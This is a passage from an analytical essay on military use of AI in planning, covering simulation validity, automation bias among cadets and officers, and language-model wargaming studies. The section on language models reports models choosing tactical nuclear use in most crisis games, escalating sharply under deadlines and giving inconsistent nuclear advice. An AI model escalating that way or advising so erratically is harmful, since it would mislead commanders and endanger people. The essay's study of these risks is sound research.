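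France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its method of estimation as "a decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework", and the ICRC insists that technical indicators can never replace a human legal judgement. Both statements concern how the person in charge should treat the estimate, but neither addresses the possibility that this person was put in charge because of it.

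### Whether deference weakens judgement

Some critics expect the damage to build up over a career. *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026) draws on Aristotle, who held that people acquire virtues by exercising them. Practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and act on it, grows through deliberation. Officers who habitually accept a machine's recommendations deliberate less, so their wisdom should fade, even if the recommendations are better than their own. After accepting the top-ranked plan fifty times, a commander might no longer notice the clinic when reviewing the next one. Ringquist and Thompson, who both teach at the US Army's staff school, call this loss of practical wisdom "moral deskilling".

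This argument is philosophical. Ringquist and Thompson report no measured decline in any officer's judgement, and they expressly decline to say whether Israeli leaders lost moral skill by using AI in Gaza. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write only that repeated deference "may erode" the capacity for complex assessment. Judgement plausibly needs practice, but commanders can still practise it when they accept advice. A commander who argues about the clinic for ten minutes and then approves Forest has deliberated as much as one who rejects it.

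Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that these tools are partly meant to take over mental work. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), she describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the computer flies the plane and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. Well-designed tools could similarly free officers for legal and strategic questions. But the example suits fuel calculations better than the choice between Road and Forest, because everyone agrees on what a good launch is and the crew finds out within seconds whether it went well.

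Any loss may show up first in people who don't yet command anything. A captain who spends years building and comparing plans by hand learns what the comparisons leave out. If software does that work instead, the gap in the captain's knowledge might appear only when the captain gets a battalion. An army could test this by giving the same problem to officers who had planned with software for a year and to officers who had not, and having both groups solve it by hand. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to train both with and without AI, which would make the test fairly easy to run.

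### Human staffs filter too

Defenders of the first view can reply that all this is also true of an ordinary staff. Brender (2025), a retired US Army major who has taught the planning process, writes in *Risk-Decision Methodology* of staffs "habituated to producing a directed COA (with two throwaways)", which means the commander gets three courses of action but only one real option. People set the weights in Schropfer's matrix, and commanders were short of time long before they had software.

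The reply is right about filtering, but a commander can often find out and change more when a human staff does it. A staff works in stages, often over hours, and NATO's process has the commander review the draft plans along the way. Software that goes from the mission to a ranked list in one pass gives the commander no such chance unless its designers build in a stop. A staff also knows which plans it discarded and can say so if the commander asks. If a developer wrote the software's discard rule years earlier, with no particular battle in mind, even an honest staff may not know that the rule exists.

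Designers could build software that records every plan it drops and the rule responsible, and that produces a new ranking in seconds. Staff officers, by comparison, forget their failed sketches and have little reason to mention the plans they discarded. Whether a filter is harmful depends on whether the commander has time to see which plans were dropped and why, change a weight or set a limit, and look at the new result. The battalion commander could then find Split and choose it, and would be freer than many commanders with an all-human staff. If the screen shows only "1. Forest", the commander can only accept or reject that plan.

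## How far a simulation's prediction can be trusted

A commander who can see every dropped plan and change every weight still has to decide whether to believe the figures. If the Forest plan really would lose four vehicles and the Road plan nine, a commander who follows the software will usually do better than one who overrules it on a hunch. But knowing how the software combined the figures doesn't help much if they are little better than guesses. Whether deferring to the software is a mistake depends on how accurate its predictions are, and that is unusually hard to find out for combat.

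### Testing a model for a stated use

Armed forces generally split the testing of a model into three tasks. Verification means checking that the program does what its designers intended. Validation means testing the model against the real world. Accreditation is an official decision to accept the model for a particular use.

The use matters because the same model can be good enough for one job and useless for another. For a training exercise, the simulated enemy at the road junction only has to put up a plausible fight. To help a commander choose between Road and Forest, the simulation has to get the difference in losses roughly right. To help the brigade decide how many replacement vehicles to send, it has to get the actual number of losses right.

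Models of physical processes are the easiest to validate, since engineers can fire many missiles and measure where they land. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) cite research showing that few other models of tactics or operations have ever been adequately validated. They want commanders to be especially wary of forecasts that do not rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. They compare such forecasts with weather forecasts, which are reliable only a week or so ahead even though the weather follows fairly well-understood laws and people have observed it for a very long time. An enemy company is harder to predict because it follows no such laws and tries to avoid being observed.

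### A battle in two equations

A very simple model shows how much can depend on one badly known number. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published it during the First World War. Suppose that Blue, the friendly side, has *B* vehicles and Red has *R*. Each Red vehicle knocks out *r* Blue vehicles a minute on average, and each Blue vehicle knocks out *b* Red ones. Then the two forces shrink at these rates:

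dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

Each side's losses per minute depend on how many enemies are still shooting at it. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red vehicles left, and b and r the number of enemy vehicles that each Blue or Red vehicle destroys per minute. The quantity bB² − rR² stays constant during the fight, because its rate of change is 2bB(−rR) − 2rR(−bB), which is zero. Red runs out of vehicles first if the quantity is positive, and Blue does if it is negative. This result, Lanchester's square law, implies that doubling the size of a force helps as much as making each vehicle four times as deadly.

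Suppose, with invented numbers, that Blue starts with 100 vehicles and Red with 120. Blue's kill rate *b* is 0.05 per minute, or one kill per vehicle every 20 minutes. Red's rate *r* is 0.03, or one kill per vehicle about every 33 minutes. The constant is 0.05 × 100² − 0.03 × 120² = 500 − 432 = 68. When Red has no vehicles left, 0.05B² must equal 68, so Blue wins with about 37 vehicles remaining.

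If *r* rises to 0.035, each Red vehicle scores a kill every 29 minutes instead of every 33. The constant becomes 500 − 504 = −4, and Red wins with about 11 vehicles left.

A program that solves these equations would be easy to verify, because the programmer can check that bB² − rR² never changes. But that check can't show whether the value chosen for *r* is right, and in a real fight *r* depends on range, cover, weather, ammunition and the skill of the crews. I doubt any intelligence officer could estimate it in advance to within four minutes per kill.

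A commander who hears only "Blue wins with 37 vehicles left" might reasonably take that for a comfortable margin, since more than a third of the force survives. In fact the winner changes if *r* is about 16 per cent higher than the staff assumed. A table that varies both *r* and the size of the Red force makes this plain:

| Red vehicles at the start | *r* = 0.025 | *r* = 0.030 | *r* = 0.035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
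| 110 | Blue wins, 63 left | Blue wins, 52 left | Blue wins, 39 left |
| 120 | Blue wins, 53 left | Blue wins, 37 left | **Red wins, 11 left** |
| 130 | Blue wins, 39 left | **Red wins, 15 left** | **Red wins, 51 left** |

The table shows that ten more Red vehicles would be enough for Blue to lose the battle, so the commander might send a drone to count Red's vehicles and look for ways to lower *r*, such as attacking behind smoke. Blue wins in six of the nine cells, but this does not mean it has a two in three chance of winning, because nobody has shown that the nine cases are equally likely.

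The table also depends on the model's assumptions, including that both sides fight to the last vehicle. Suppose instead that each side retreats once it has lost 30 per cent of its force. With 120 Red vehicles and *r* at 0.035, Blue reaches that point when Red has lost 29.7 per cent. The outcome then depends on which side's crews hold on slightly longer, which the equations don't model.

### Why history is a poor test

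Modern simulations are far more detailed than this. *Event Prediction for Modeling Mental Simulation in Naturalistic Decision Making* (Kunde, 2005) describes how modellers were moving away from Lanchester's equations and towards simulating individual soldiers. But many of the "decisions" in these simulations still rested on overly simple rules. Extra detail can also make validation harder, because every new weapon or behaviour adds numbers like *r* that somebody has to estimate.

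Running a simulation from the starting positions of a past battle is a weak test of its predictions, because each battle happens only once. If the simulation gives Blue a 70 per cent chance of winning and Blue loses, the prediction may still have been right. To find out whether its 70 per cent predictions come true 70 per cent of the time, analysts would need many battles with similar forces, terrain and weapons, and honest records from both sides. They rarely have these, and the battles they do have may be a poor guide to a new kind of war. Probasco and colleagues give an example from image recognition, where software trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston may not be able to do so in Germany or Russia.

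The second difficulty is modelling people. The National Research Council's *Modeling Human and Organizational Behavior* (1998) reported users' complaints that simulated decision-makers were too predictable and too much alike. Simulations made little allowance for stress, fatigue, experience or differing attitudes to risk, and the Council added that they left out errors of judgement that people are known to make.

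In one of the Council's examples, a commander has to move 50 badly wounded soldiers to safety. The vehicle has an even chance of getting off the battlefield, and otherwise everyone on board dies. It can then take a highway to a hospital where all 50 should survive, with a 10 per cent risk of an ambush that kills them all, or a safe mountain road to a small clinic where 40 should survive. Before the vehicle leaves, the highway saves an average of 0.5 × 0.9 × 50 = 22.5 soldiers and the mountain road saves 20. Once the vehicle is off the battlefield, the averages are 45 and 40.

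The highway is better on average at both decision points, so a simulated commander who maximises the expected number of survivors never changes plan. Research suggests that a real commander would often choose the highway at first, then switch to the mountain road once the worst is over. The experiments used gambles for money, so it is uncertain how often commanders would switch. If enough of them did, a simulation that omits this tendency would predict the wrong route for the convoy.

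Some of these problems can be fixed. Kunde built a simulated platoon commander that could predict a short way ahead, and in preliminary experiments its predictions and decisions fell within the range of those of human participants.

The enemy's actions are harder to predict, because he can respond to the prediction. If Blue's simulation favours Forest and Red owns a similar one, Red has a reason to ambush the logging track. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting where the enemy will move to predicting what an opponent will play in rock, paper, scissors. More data can show how often an opponent has played rock but can't determine what he will play next, and he can change his habits if he notices the analysis.

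### The casualty estimates of 1991

The Gulf War is the best-known case in which analysts published forecasts and could soon compare them with the outcome. In January 1991 Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution estimated American casualties in a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. He used his Adaptive Dynamic Model, which he had designed as an alternative to Lanchester's equations. His estimates ran from roughly 3,000 to 16,000 casualties, including about 1,000 to 4,000 deaths. About 150 Americans died in combat and fewer than 500 were wounded, which together was about a fifth of his lowest estimate.

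Epstein gave a wide range, as a careful analyst should, but the outcome still fell outside it. A range accounts only for the uncertainties that the analyst thought of varying. In 1996, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that American losses were so low because the Americans used superior weapons against an enemy who made serious mistakes, such as preparing poor defensive positions. His evidence included simulated re-runs of the tank battle of 73 Easting, in which American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis made fewer mistakes or the Americans lost some of their technical advantages. A simulation may be useful for explaining a battle once people know how both sides fought, even when similar tools forecast the war badly.

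An error like this can lead a commander to choose the wrong plan, even if the model exaggerates losses on both Road and Forest by the same factor. Forest still loses fewer vehicles, but the commander also cares about time. When an hour's delay was worth one vehicle, Forest scored 12 and Road 14, where lower is better. If true losses are a fifth of the predicted ones, Road loses 1.8 vehicles and Forest 0.8. The scores become 6.8 for Road and 8.8 for Forest, so Road is the better plan.

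This war is only one case, and critics of simulation can easily make too much of it. The prediction was too high, but it might equally have been too low against a better-led army. The case does show that actual outcomes can fall outside a published range.

### Language models as players and planners

A staff can also ask a language model to predict what the enemy will do, or to play the enemy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies from 2024 that drew attention to the risks. Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations and found that most models escalated suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. These results are out of date, because developers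 have since released several generations of newer models.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer language models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crisis games, with 329 turns in all. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

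The rules of the game probably account for some of the escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough territory won outright, so players had a reason to escalate. No humans played, so nobody knows how generals would have behaved under the same rules. Of the three all-out nuclear wars, only Gemini's was deliberate. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but a random accident that Payne had built into the game moved it to the top of the scale.

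The games with deadlines are more worrying for anyone who wants to forecast an opponent with a language model. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games without a deadline, but it won six of eight with one. Its typical peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to a level beyond threatening all-out strikes. Its opponents had often forecast its moves well until it escalated. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened an all-out attack, and Claude lost. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. But a staff that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have badly underestimated how far it could escalate.

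Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested whether models give consistent advice when asked the same question repeatedly. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country that was asking and, for some scenarios, the wording. They put each version to each of eight models five times, with the possible answers in random order, which produced about 380,000 responses. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Nuclear options included threats, and the models recommended actual nuclear use in under 2 per cent of responses.

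If a staff asks a language model a question once and puts the answer on a slide, the commander cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again. Asking five times takes almost no extra effort and shows the commander how much the answers vary, much like the table of Blue and Red victories. Even if the answers agree, they may not be accurate. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

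Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines. They had no human answers for comparison, and multiple-choice questions leave out much of what a real adviser might suggest, such as asking for more information.

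*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models on mission analysis, the stage of military planning before any plan exists. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief. Another model then graded the brief against requirements that planning experts had written for that crisis, 1,257 in total across ten crises. The best model met 62 per cent of the requirements. Across the main group of sixteen models, the briefs included 58 per cent of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those that a planner would have to infer.

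About six in ten failures were omissions. A commander can question a wrong statement but may not notice a missing one. The models were particularly weak at listing the information a commander would need for later decisions, and met only 31 per cent of those requirements. If the battalion's brief omits the possibility of an ambush on the logging track, the staff is less likely to simulate one.

The test included no briefs written by humans, so its results don't establish that human staffs do better. Four human planners graded a sample of the answers, and their agreement with one another was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lead researchers work for Scale AI, which leads the Thunderforge project, though the results are unfavorable to the technology.

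Success also varies greatly between problems. In *WGSR-Bench* (2025), a test of strategic reasoning, a language model played computer wargames against ready-made opponents. It won 65 per cent of its games in some scenarios and 5 per cent in another. In one scenario it won every game against the Blue opponent and none against the Red opponent. A commander who faces only one scenario could not see this variation in an average over all of them.

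Winning may be the wrong measure of a military language model. *WARBENCH* (2026) points out that most evaluations measure tactical success, such as enemy casualties or ground gained. A model that scores well on these could still favour battles of attrition with heavy losses or ignore legal limits.

These studies show that a model's advice can change with a deadline, a different country or a repeat of the same question, and that it can omit important points. Each study tested models without a human decision-maker, so the results do not show what a commander would do with such advice. A good staff might catch most of the omissions. The Army War College games included people, and Wilcox and Metcalf report that earlier trials there found language models unreliable at calculation, geography and long-term memory. But they call their evidence anecdotal, and the system in the July game ran on GPT-4o,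 which newer models have long since surpassed.

### Exploring decisions or predicting results

Many wargamers think prediction is the wrong goal for a wargame. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), who work at the U.S. Naval War College, argue in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that wargames are for studying how people decide under pressure and with incomplete information. In their view, a wargame is valuable because it shows what commanders do when a carrier sinks or a plan fails, not because it forecasts who wins.

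Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said that players at the Naval War College had fought the war with Japan so often, and in so many ways, that nothing in it surprised him except the kamikaze attacks. This is the recollection of a commander who won, and it doesn't test the method. Still, it suggests that the games helped by covering many possibilities, so no single game had to be right. The exception matters just as much, because the games did not prepare him for attacks that the players had never imagined.

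Compton and colleagues worry most about false precision. Players can question and argue with a human umpire who rules that a carrier survives a missile attack, but they often accept the same ruling from a computer, even though it may depend on guesses about enemy behaviour hidden deep in the code. The effects of those guesses compound over several days of simulated combat between thousands of ships and aircraft. Players may also start trying to beat the program and learn lessons that would fail against a real enemy.

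They support using models for narrower jobs. A simulation can work out which sensors detect which ships, because detection is mostly physics. Analysts can also simulate common engagements in advance, such as a submarine against mines, and give the umpires a range of likely results. Similarly, Probasco and colleagues advise trusting predictions most where they rest on physical laws.

Modellers can fairly reply that wargames would be more rigorous with models in them. Compton and colleagues report that critics of the Navy's games make this argument and complain that the games ignore modern data science. An umpire who decides that the carrier survives is also using a model, but an unwritten one. Another umpire might disagree, and nobody can rerun the first umpire's judgement with one assumption changed. Anyone can rerun Lanchester's equations that way in a minute, which is how the weakness of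 the first result came to light. Payne adds that language models could play thousands of games that would be far too expensive with people, provided researchers first establish where the models do and don't reason like humans.

Human games are also open to error and abuse. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), written by a group of experienced wargamers, warns that the real opposite of a valid, useful game is one that looks valid but misleads the decision-maker. It notes that scientific fraud tends to occur where people think they already know the answer, are under career pressure and work in a field where nobody expects exact replication. All three conditions exist in wargaming. The paper recommends, among other things, that Blue be able to lose and that the game's sponsor neither play Blue nor act as umpire.

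I think the wargamers are right about what a game can establish, but a commander cannot choose a plan by exploration alone. A game might show that Red could ambush the logging track. To choose between Road and Forest, the commander still has to predict how likely an ambush is and how bad it would be.

Those predictions do not always have to be precise. With the earlier figures, Forest lost fewer vehicles than Road on average as long as the chance of an ambush was below 5/9, or about 56 per cent. If Forest would really lose 20 vehicles in an ambush instead of the predicted 13, the threshold falls to 5/16, or about 31 per cent. The intelligence officer put the chance at one in four, which is below both thresholds, so Forest remains the better plan on losses alone. If the officer had put it at one in two, the same error would have reversed the choice, and the commander would have had good reason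 to scout the track before trusting either number.

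## Whether officers rely too much on machine advice

A commander who knows that a loss estimate is unreliable can send a patrol down the logging track before trusting it. Proponents of the second view assume that many commanders won't, because people tend to accept machine advice. But people can also reject good advice because it came from a machine. Experiments can measure both tendencies, though few have used soldiers and even fewer have involved planning.

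### Wrong advice at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They thought officers might rely too much on software because battle rewards speed and few officers know the software's technical limits, an expectation Defense One (2026) highlighted in its coverage. They also saw reasons to expect less bias, since the US Military Academy at West Point teaches its cadets about AI and the cadets can expect to use it when lives are at stake.

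In May 2025, 236 cadets took a survey in which they decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They judged by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden.

The cadet gave a first answer and then usually received advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and the cadet could keep the first answer or switch. In about one round in nine, the cadet received no advice and the first answer stood.

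The comparison group came from a survey that used the same task in nine countries, described in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Automation bias was measured only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. A statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI predicts that, when the advice was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3). On both measures, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

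Cadets responded to advice from an AI much as they did to advice from a human. Across all ten rounds, they switched 6.5 per cent of the time after AI advice and 6.1 per cent after human advice. Their response depended more on how the adviser's testing was described. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The similarity between the AI and human figures gives some support to the first view's comparison between a simulation and a staff officer.

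### Which trials the percentages cover

The figures of 3.9 and 8.3 per cent probably describe much the same behaviour with different denominators. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals suggest that they also counted trials in which the two agreed. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, the design should produce about 524 trials with AI advice. The reported total is 516, so very few trials could have been excluded. For the public, the design implies 1,560 trials and the reported total is 1,592.

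If those totals cover every easier trial with AI advice, about half of the trials had wrong advice and half had right advice. The percentages then change as follows:

| | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| As a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| As a share of the half with wrong advice | 7.8% | 18.0% |
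| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 | 718 |
| As a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| As a share of the half with right advice | 89% | 90% |

The recalculated rates for wrong advice, 7.8 and 18.0 per cent, are very close to the model's predictions of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The main finding therefore still holds, and the higher pair of figures is the better guide to what happens when a machine is wrong.

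The figures for algorithm aversion are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, which would make aversion over ten times as common as automation bias. But if the table is right, cadets refused to switch in 89 per cent of the trials with correct advice, which is hard to believe of people who got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. Probably many of them had already given the right answer, kept it when the AI agreed, and were coded as rejecting the advice. Such agreement did occur, since a sample screen in the paper shows an adviser calling an aircraft friendly after the participant had already done so.

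A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose cadets' first answers were right 77 per cent of the time, as in practice. Of about 258 trials with right advice, cadets would have begun with the right answer in 199 and had no good advice to reject. In the other 59, they would have switched about 29 times and kept a wrong answer about 30 times. They would have rejected good advice in half of the trials where they could, but in only 6 per cent of all trials with AI advice. If the time limit cut first-answer accuracy to 60 per cent, the rejection rate in disagreements would rise to 72 per cent.

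The 44 per cent figure does not measure how often cadets resisted good advice, though they may well have done so often. The similar figure for the public does not show that the two groups were equally averse to advice. To compare them, researchers would need to count only the trials in which the first answer differed from the advice.

The paper is also inconsistent about the overall rate of switching, which is 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public in the text, but 14 and 23 per cent in the summary tables. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. Cadets switched less often than the public in both sets of figures.

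### What the aircraft task leaves out

The two groups differed in more than military training. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is a fair point about the task itself, but whether people follow an AI's advice could depend on what they have seen AI get wrong. The cadets were also volunteers (236 of the 529 the course director emailed). Of these, 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public group.

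They were also better at the task. The public's average practice score was 52 per cent, and guessing would have scored about 50. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their first answer, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to explain all of it. Kahn and colleagues think training helped but say they cannot prove it.

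The design makes it hard to say what good reliance would have looked like. The advice was right about half the time, which is no better than chance. A participant who ignored it in every round would have relied on it exactly as much as its accuracy warranted, yet would have counted as averse whenever it was right. The "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one, and participants could not have discovered this because they received no feedback after the practice rounds. Cadets who gave more weight to the tested adviser were relying on its label, as a commander might when told that a simulation is "validated". This is reasonable if such labels are usually accurate.

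A long run of good advice may be more dangerous than a label. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. The aircraft survey could not reproduce this because nobody saw the adviser proved right over time. A battalion staff that has seen ten correct fuel forecasts might not check the eleventh, even if the weather has changed.

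The task also differs from a commander's decision because participants could see the aircraft for themselves, whereas nobody can see Forest's four lost vehicles before the battle. The harder rounds, in which a whole feature was hidden and checking was impossible, are the closest match to a combat forecast, but Kahn and colleagues had good reason to exclude them. In the nine-country survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

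Participants also gave an answer before they saw any advice. But a commander often sees the simulation's result first, and the flight-planning experiments of the 1990s suggest that an early suggestion can influence all the reasoning that follows.

Finally, the survey could not detect errors of omission, such as the battalion's failure to scout the ridge, because participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer. The cadets were also training to be second lieutenants and took the survey for a small amount of course credit. Their answers are weak evidence of how a colonel would treat machine advice with four staff officers waiting and an attack to launch before dark.

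### Whether knowing about AI helps

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to trust it about the right amount. This resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their grasp of a subject.

They tested the theory on about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each respondent received a score for AI background that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest score, peaked at 25 per cent for those with middling scores and fell to 16 per cent for those with the highest.

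The curve has the predicted shape, but it shows only how often people changed their answers, not whether they improved them. The fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that experts spotted more bad advice, or that they had become more stubborn and rejected good advice too. The far end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, while the highest score was about 0.9, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

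A stricter measure in the appendix, which gives better support, counts only changes from wrong to right after right advice and from right to wrong after wrong advice. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of these changes were improvements for those who knew little about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew most. This is some evidence that knowing about AI helps people choose when to switch, at least if they are unsure of themselves.

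Confidence also affected how often people changed their answers after AI advice. People who got no practice rounds right switched more than 25 per cent of the time, and people with perfect scores switched 18 per cent of the time. An experienced commander may therefore resist a simulation more than a cadet would. Whether this protects the battalion depends on whether the commander's confidence is deserved, and commanders rarely get to test their confidence as the participants did, in five practice rounds with immediate feedback.

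West Point cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background score and the comparable public averaged 0.25, calculated the same way. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that cadets were further along the curve towards good calibration. In their model, however, AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. The model tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could easily have missed a curve that rises and then falls, but its result provides no evidence that knowing about AI set the cadets apart.

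The cadets seemed interested in AI but sceptical of it. They were more likely than the public to find it exciting, but also more likely to call it dangerous. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points. Among the public, more people agreed than disagreed, by 27 points.

### What senior officers say they trust

Most of the evidence on older officers is self-reported. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military draws its future generals and admirals from such officers.

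Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a scenario at once to find out which ones matter. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army might use in a large war. Nine features varied randomly, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much it acted on its own, and how many civilians died. After each description, officers rated their trust from one (strong distrust) to five (strong trust), and Lushenko rescaled the ratings to run from zero to one. Because the features varied independently, he could compare average trust in highly precise systems with average trust in less precise ones.

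Officers trusted more precise systems more, with average trust of 0.70 for the most precise, 0.62 for the middle level and 0.59 for the least precise. They also trusted AI more when a person kept some control over it, when it worked under international regulation, and when it collected intelligence instead of carrying out strikes. Lushenko concludes that officers weigh a definite set of considerations and do not defer to machines uncritically, as some scholars claim they do.

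However, the effects are modest. On the original scale, trust averaged about 3.4 for the least precise systems and 3.8 for the most precise, so even the least precise were trusted slightly more than distrusted. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) described service members as questioning the merits of working with AI in a war against a powerful adversary. Average trust a little above the midpoint seems compatible with such wary acceptance.

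Saying that one trusts a system is also different from relying on it. No officer in the experiment received a recommendation that might have been wrong, so the results cannot show whether any of them would have caught the mistake. The officers also read a description of how precise each system was, information that a commander looking at a simulated loss figure seldom has. An officer who sincerely believes in trusting only precise systems can still accept an imprecise one that produces a tidy chart.

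### Reliance in planning exercises

The trial of SWAP, the Norwegian planning prototype, was much closer to a commander's actual problem. In February 2019, 52 final-year cadets formed 17 small planning groups. Each group prepared a decision briefing for one battalion with SWAP and another for a different battalion with a paper map, spending two hours on each. About half of the groups used SWAP first. In principle, this design lets researchers compare the same people with and without a simulation.

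The published results are mostly user feedback. Seehuus and colleagues designed the trial to test several hypotheses about analytical and intuitive thinking, but wrote that the analysis was not ready. They also told the cadets that trying out SWAP mattered more than producing a good briefing, which they acknowledge made the comparison with paper maps somewhat unfair. The simulation ran about seven times faster than real time, too slowly for the cadets to both simulate several courses of action and finish a briefing. In a later article on the trial, *Krigsspill i operasjonsplanlegging*, Bråthen (2022) adds that cadets could explore courses of action and produce a briefing quickly after a short introduction.

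Neither publication reports a measure of over-reliance, though the trial could have provided one. The user manual warned cadets about several known faults. The route planner calculated travel times for a single tank, so a column of vehicles would take longer. Artillery had no effect in the simulation, and engineers clearing a minefield just waited there for an hour. Seehuus and colleagues could have counted how many briefings added time for a column or mentioned artillery's lack of effect, but their report gives no such count.

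The one briefing slide reproduced in the paper may show officers relying too much on a simulation. It predicted the highest losses of engineers "based on simulation" and recommended keeping the engineers behind another unit until they reached the minefields. Those losses came from a model in which engineers stood still for an hour and artillery did nothing. The slide mentioned that the group had simulated the plan only as far as one objective, but not that the model had these faults.

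The cadets presented a doubtful result as a firm one. The cause could be automation bias, haste, or a reasonable decision to use the software as instructed. The recommendation to protect the engineers makes sense even if the predicted losses are wrong.

Other comments from the cadets suggest caution about machines. They liked that SWAP simulates whole units, because they had seen individual vehicles behave badly in other simulators. Some wanted to draw their own routes without using the route planner at all. This might reflect an aversion to machine advice, or they might simply have known where they wanted to go.

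A second exercise tested AI with more experienced officers. In June 2025, Swedish and Norwegian researchers gave the same scenario to three planning teams at Comprehensive Shield, a three-week staff exercise for master's students at Norway's defence university college. One team used NATO's planning method without AI, another used the same method with AI, and the third combined AI with an approach based on systems thinking and design. According to the Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise*, the benefits included more creativity, better support for decisions and less mental effort.

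The university's account mentions no measure of over-reliance. Less mental effort isn't clear evidence of it, since a team might have spent the effort it saved on questioning the plan, or might have questioned the plan less. With only one team for each method, the effects of the AI are also hard to separate from those of the people. The team using NATO's method consulted the AI continuously, while the design team used it less because its format didn't suit their way of working. How much a staff relies on a tool can therefore depend on convenience as well as accuracy.

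Other planning trials have mainly compared people with software. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the US Army's staff college that compared a traditional staff of 14 students with two students using AI agents. *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compares machine-made plans with those of 17 human teams at NATO's 2025 Locked Shields cyber-defence exercise. Such comparisons can show whether a small team with software matches a large one without it. Researchers would have to know which mistakes the software made, and preferably plant some, to show whether the small team notices them.

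### Whether rejecting good advice is the larger error

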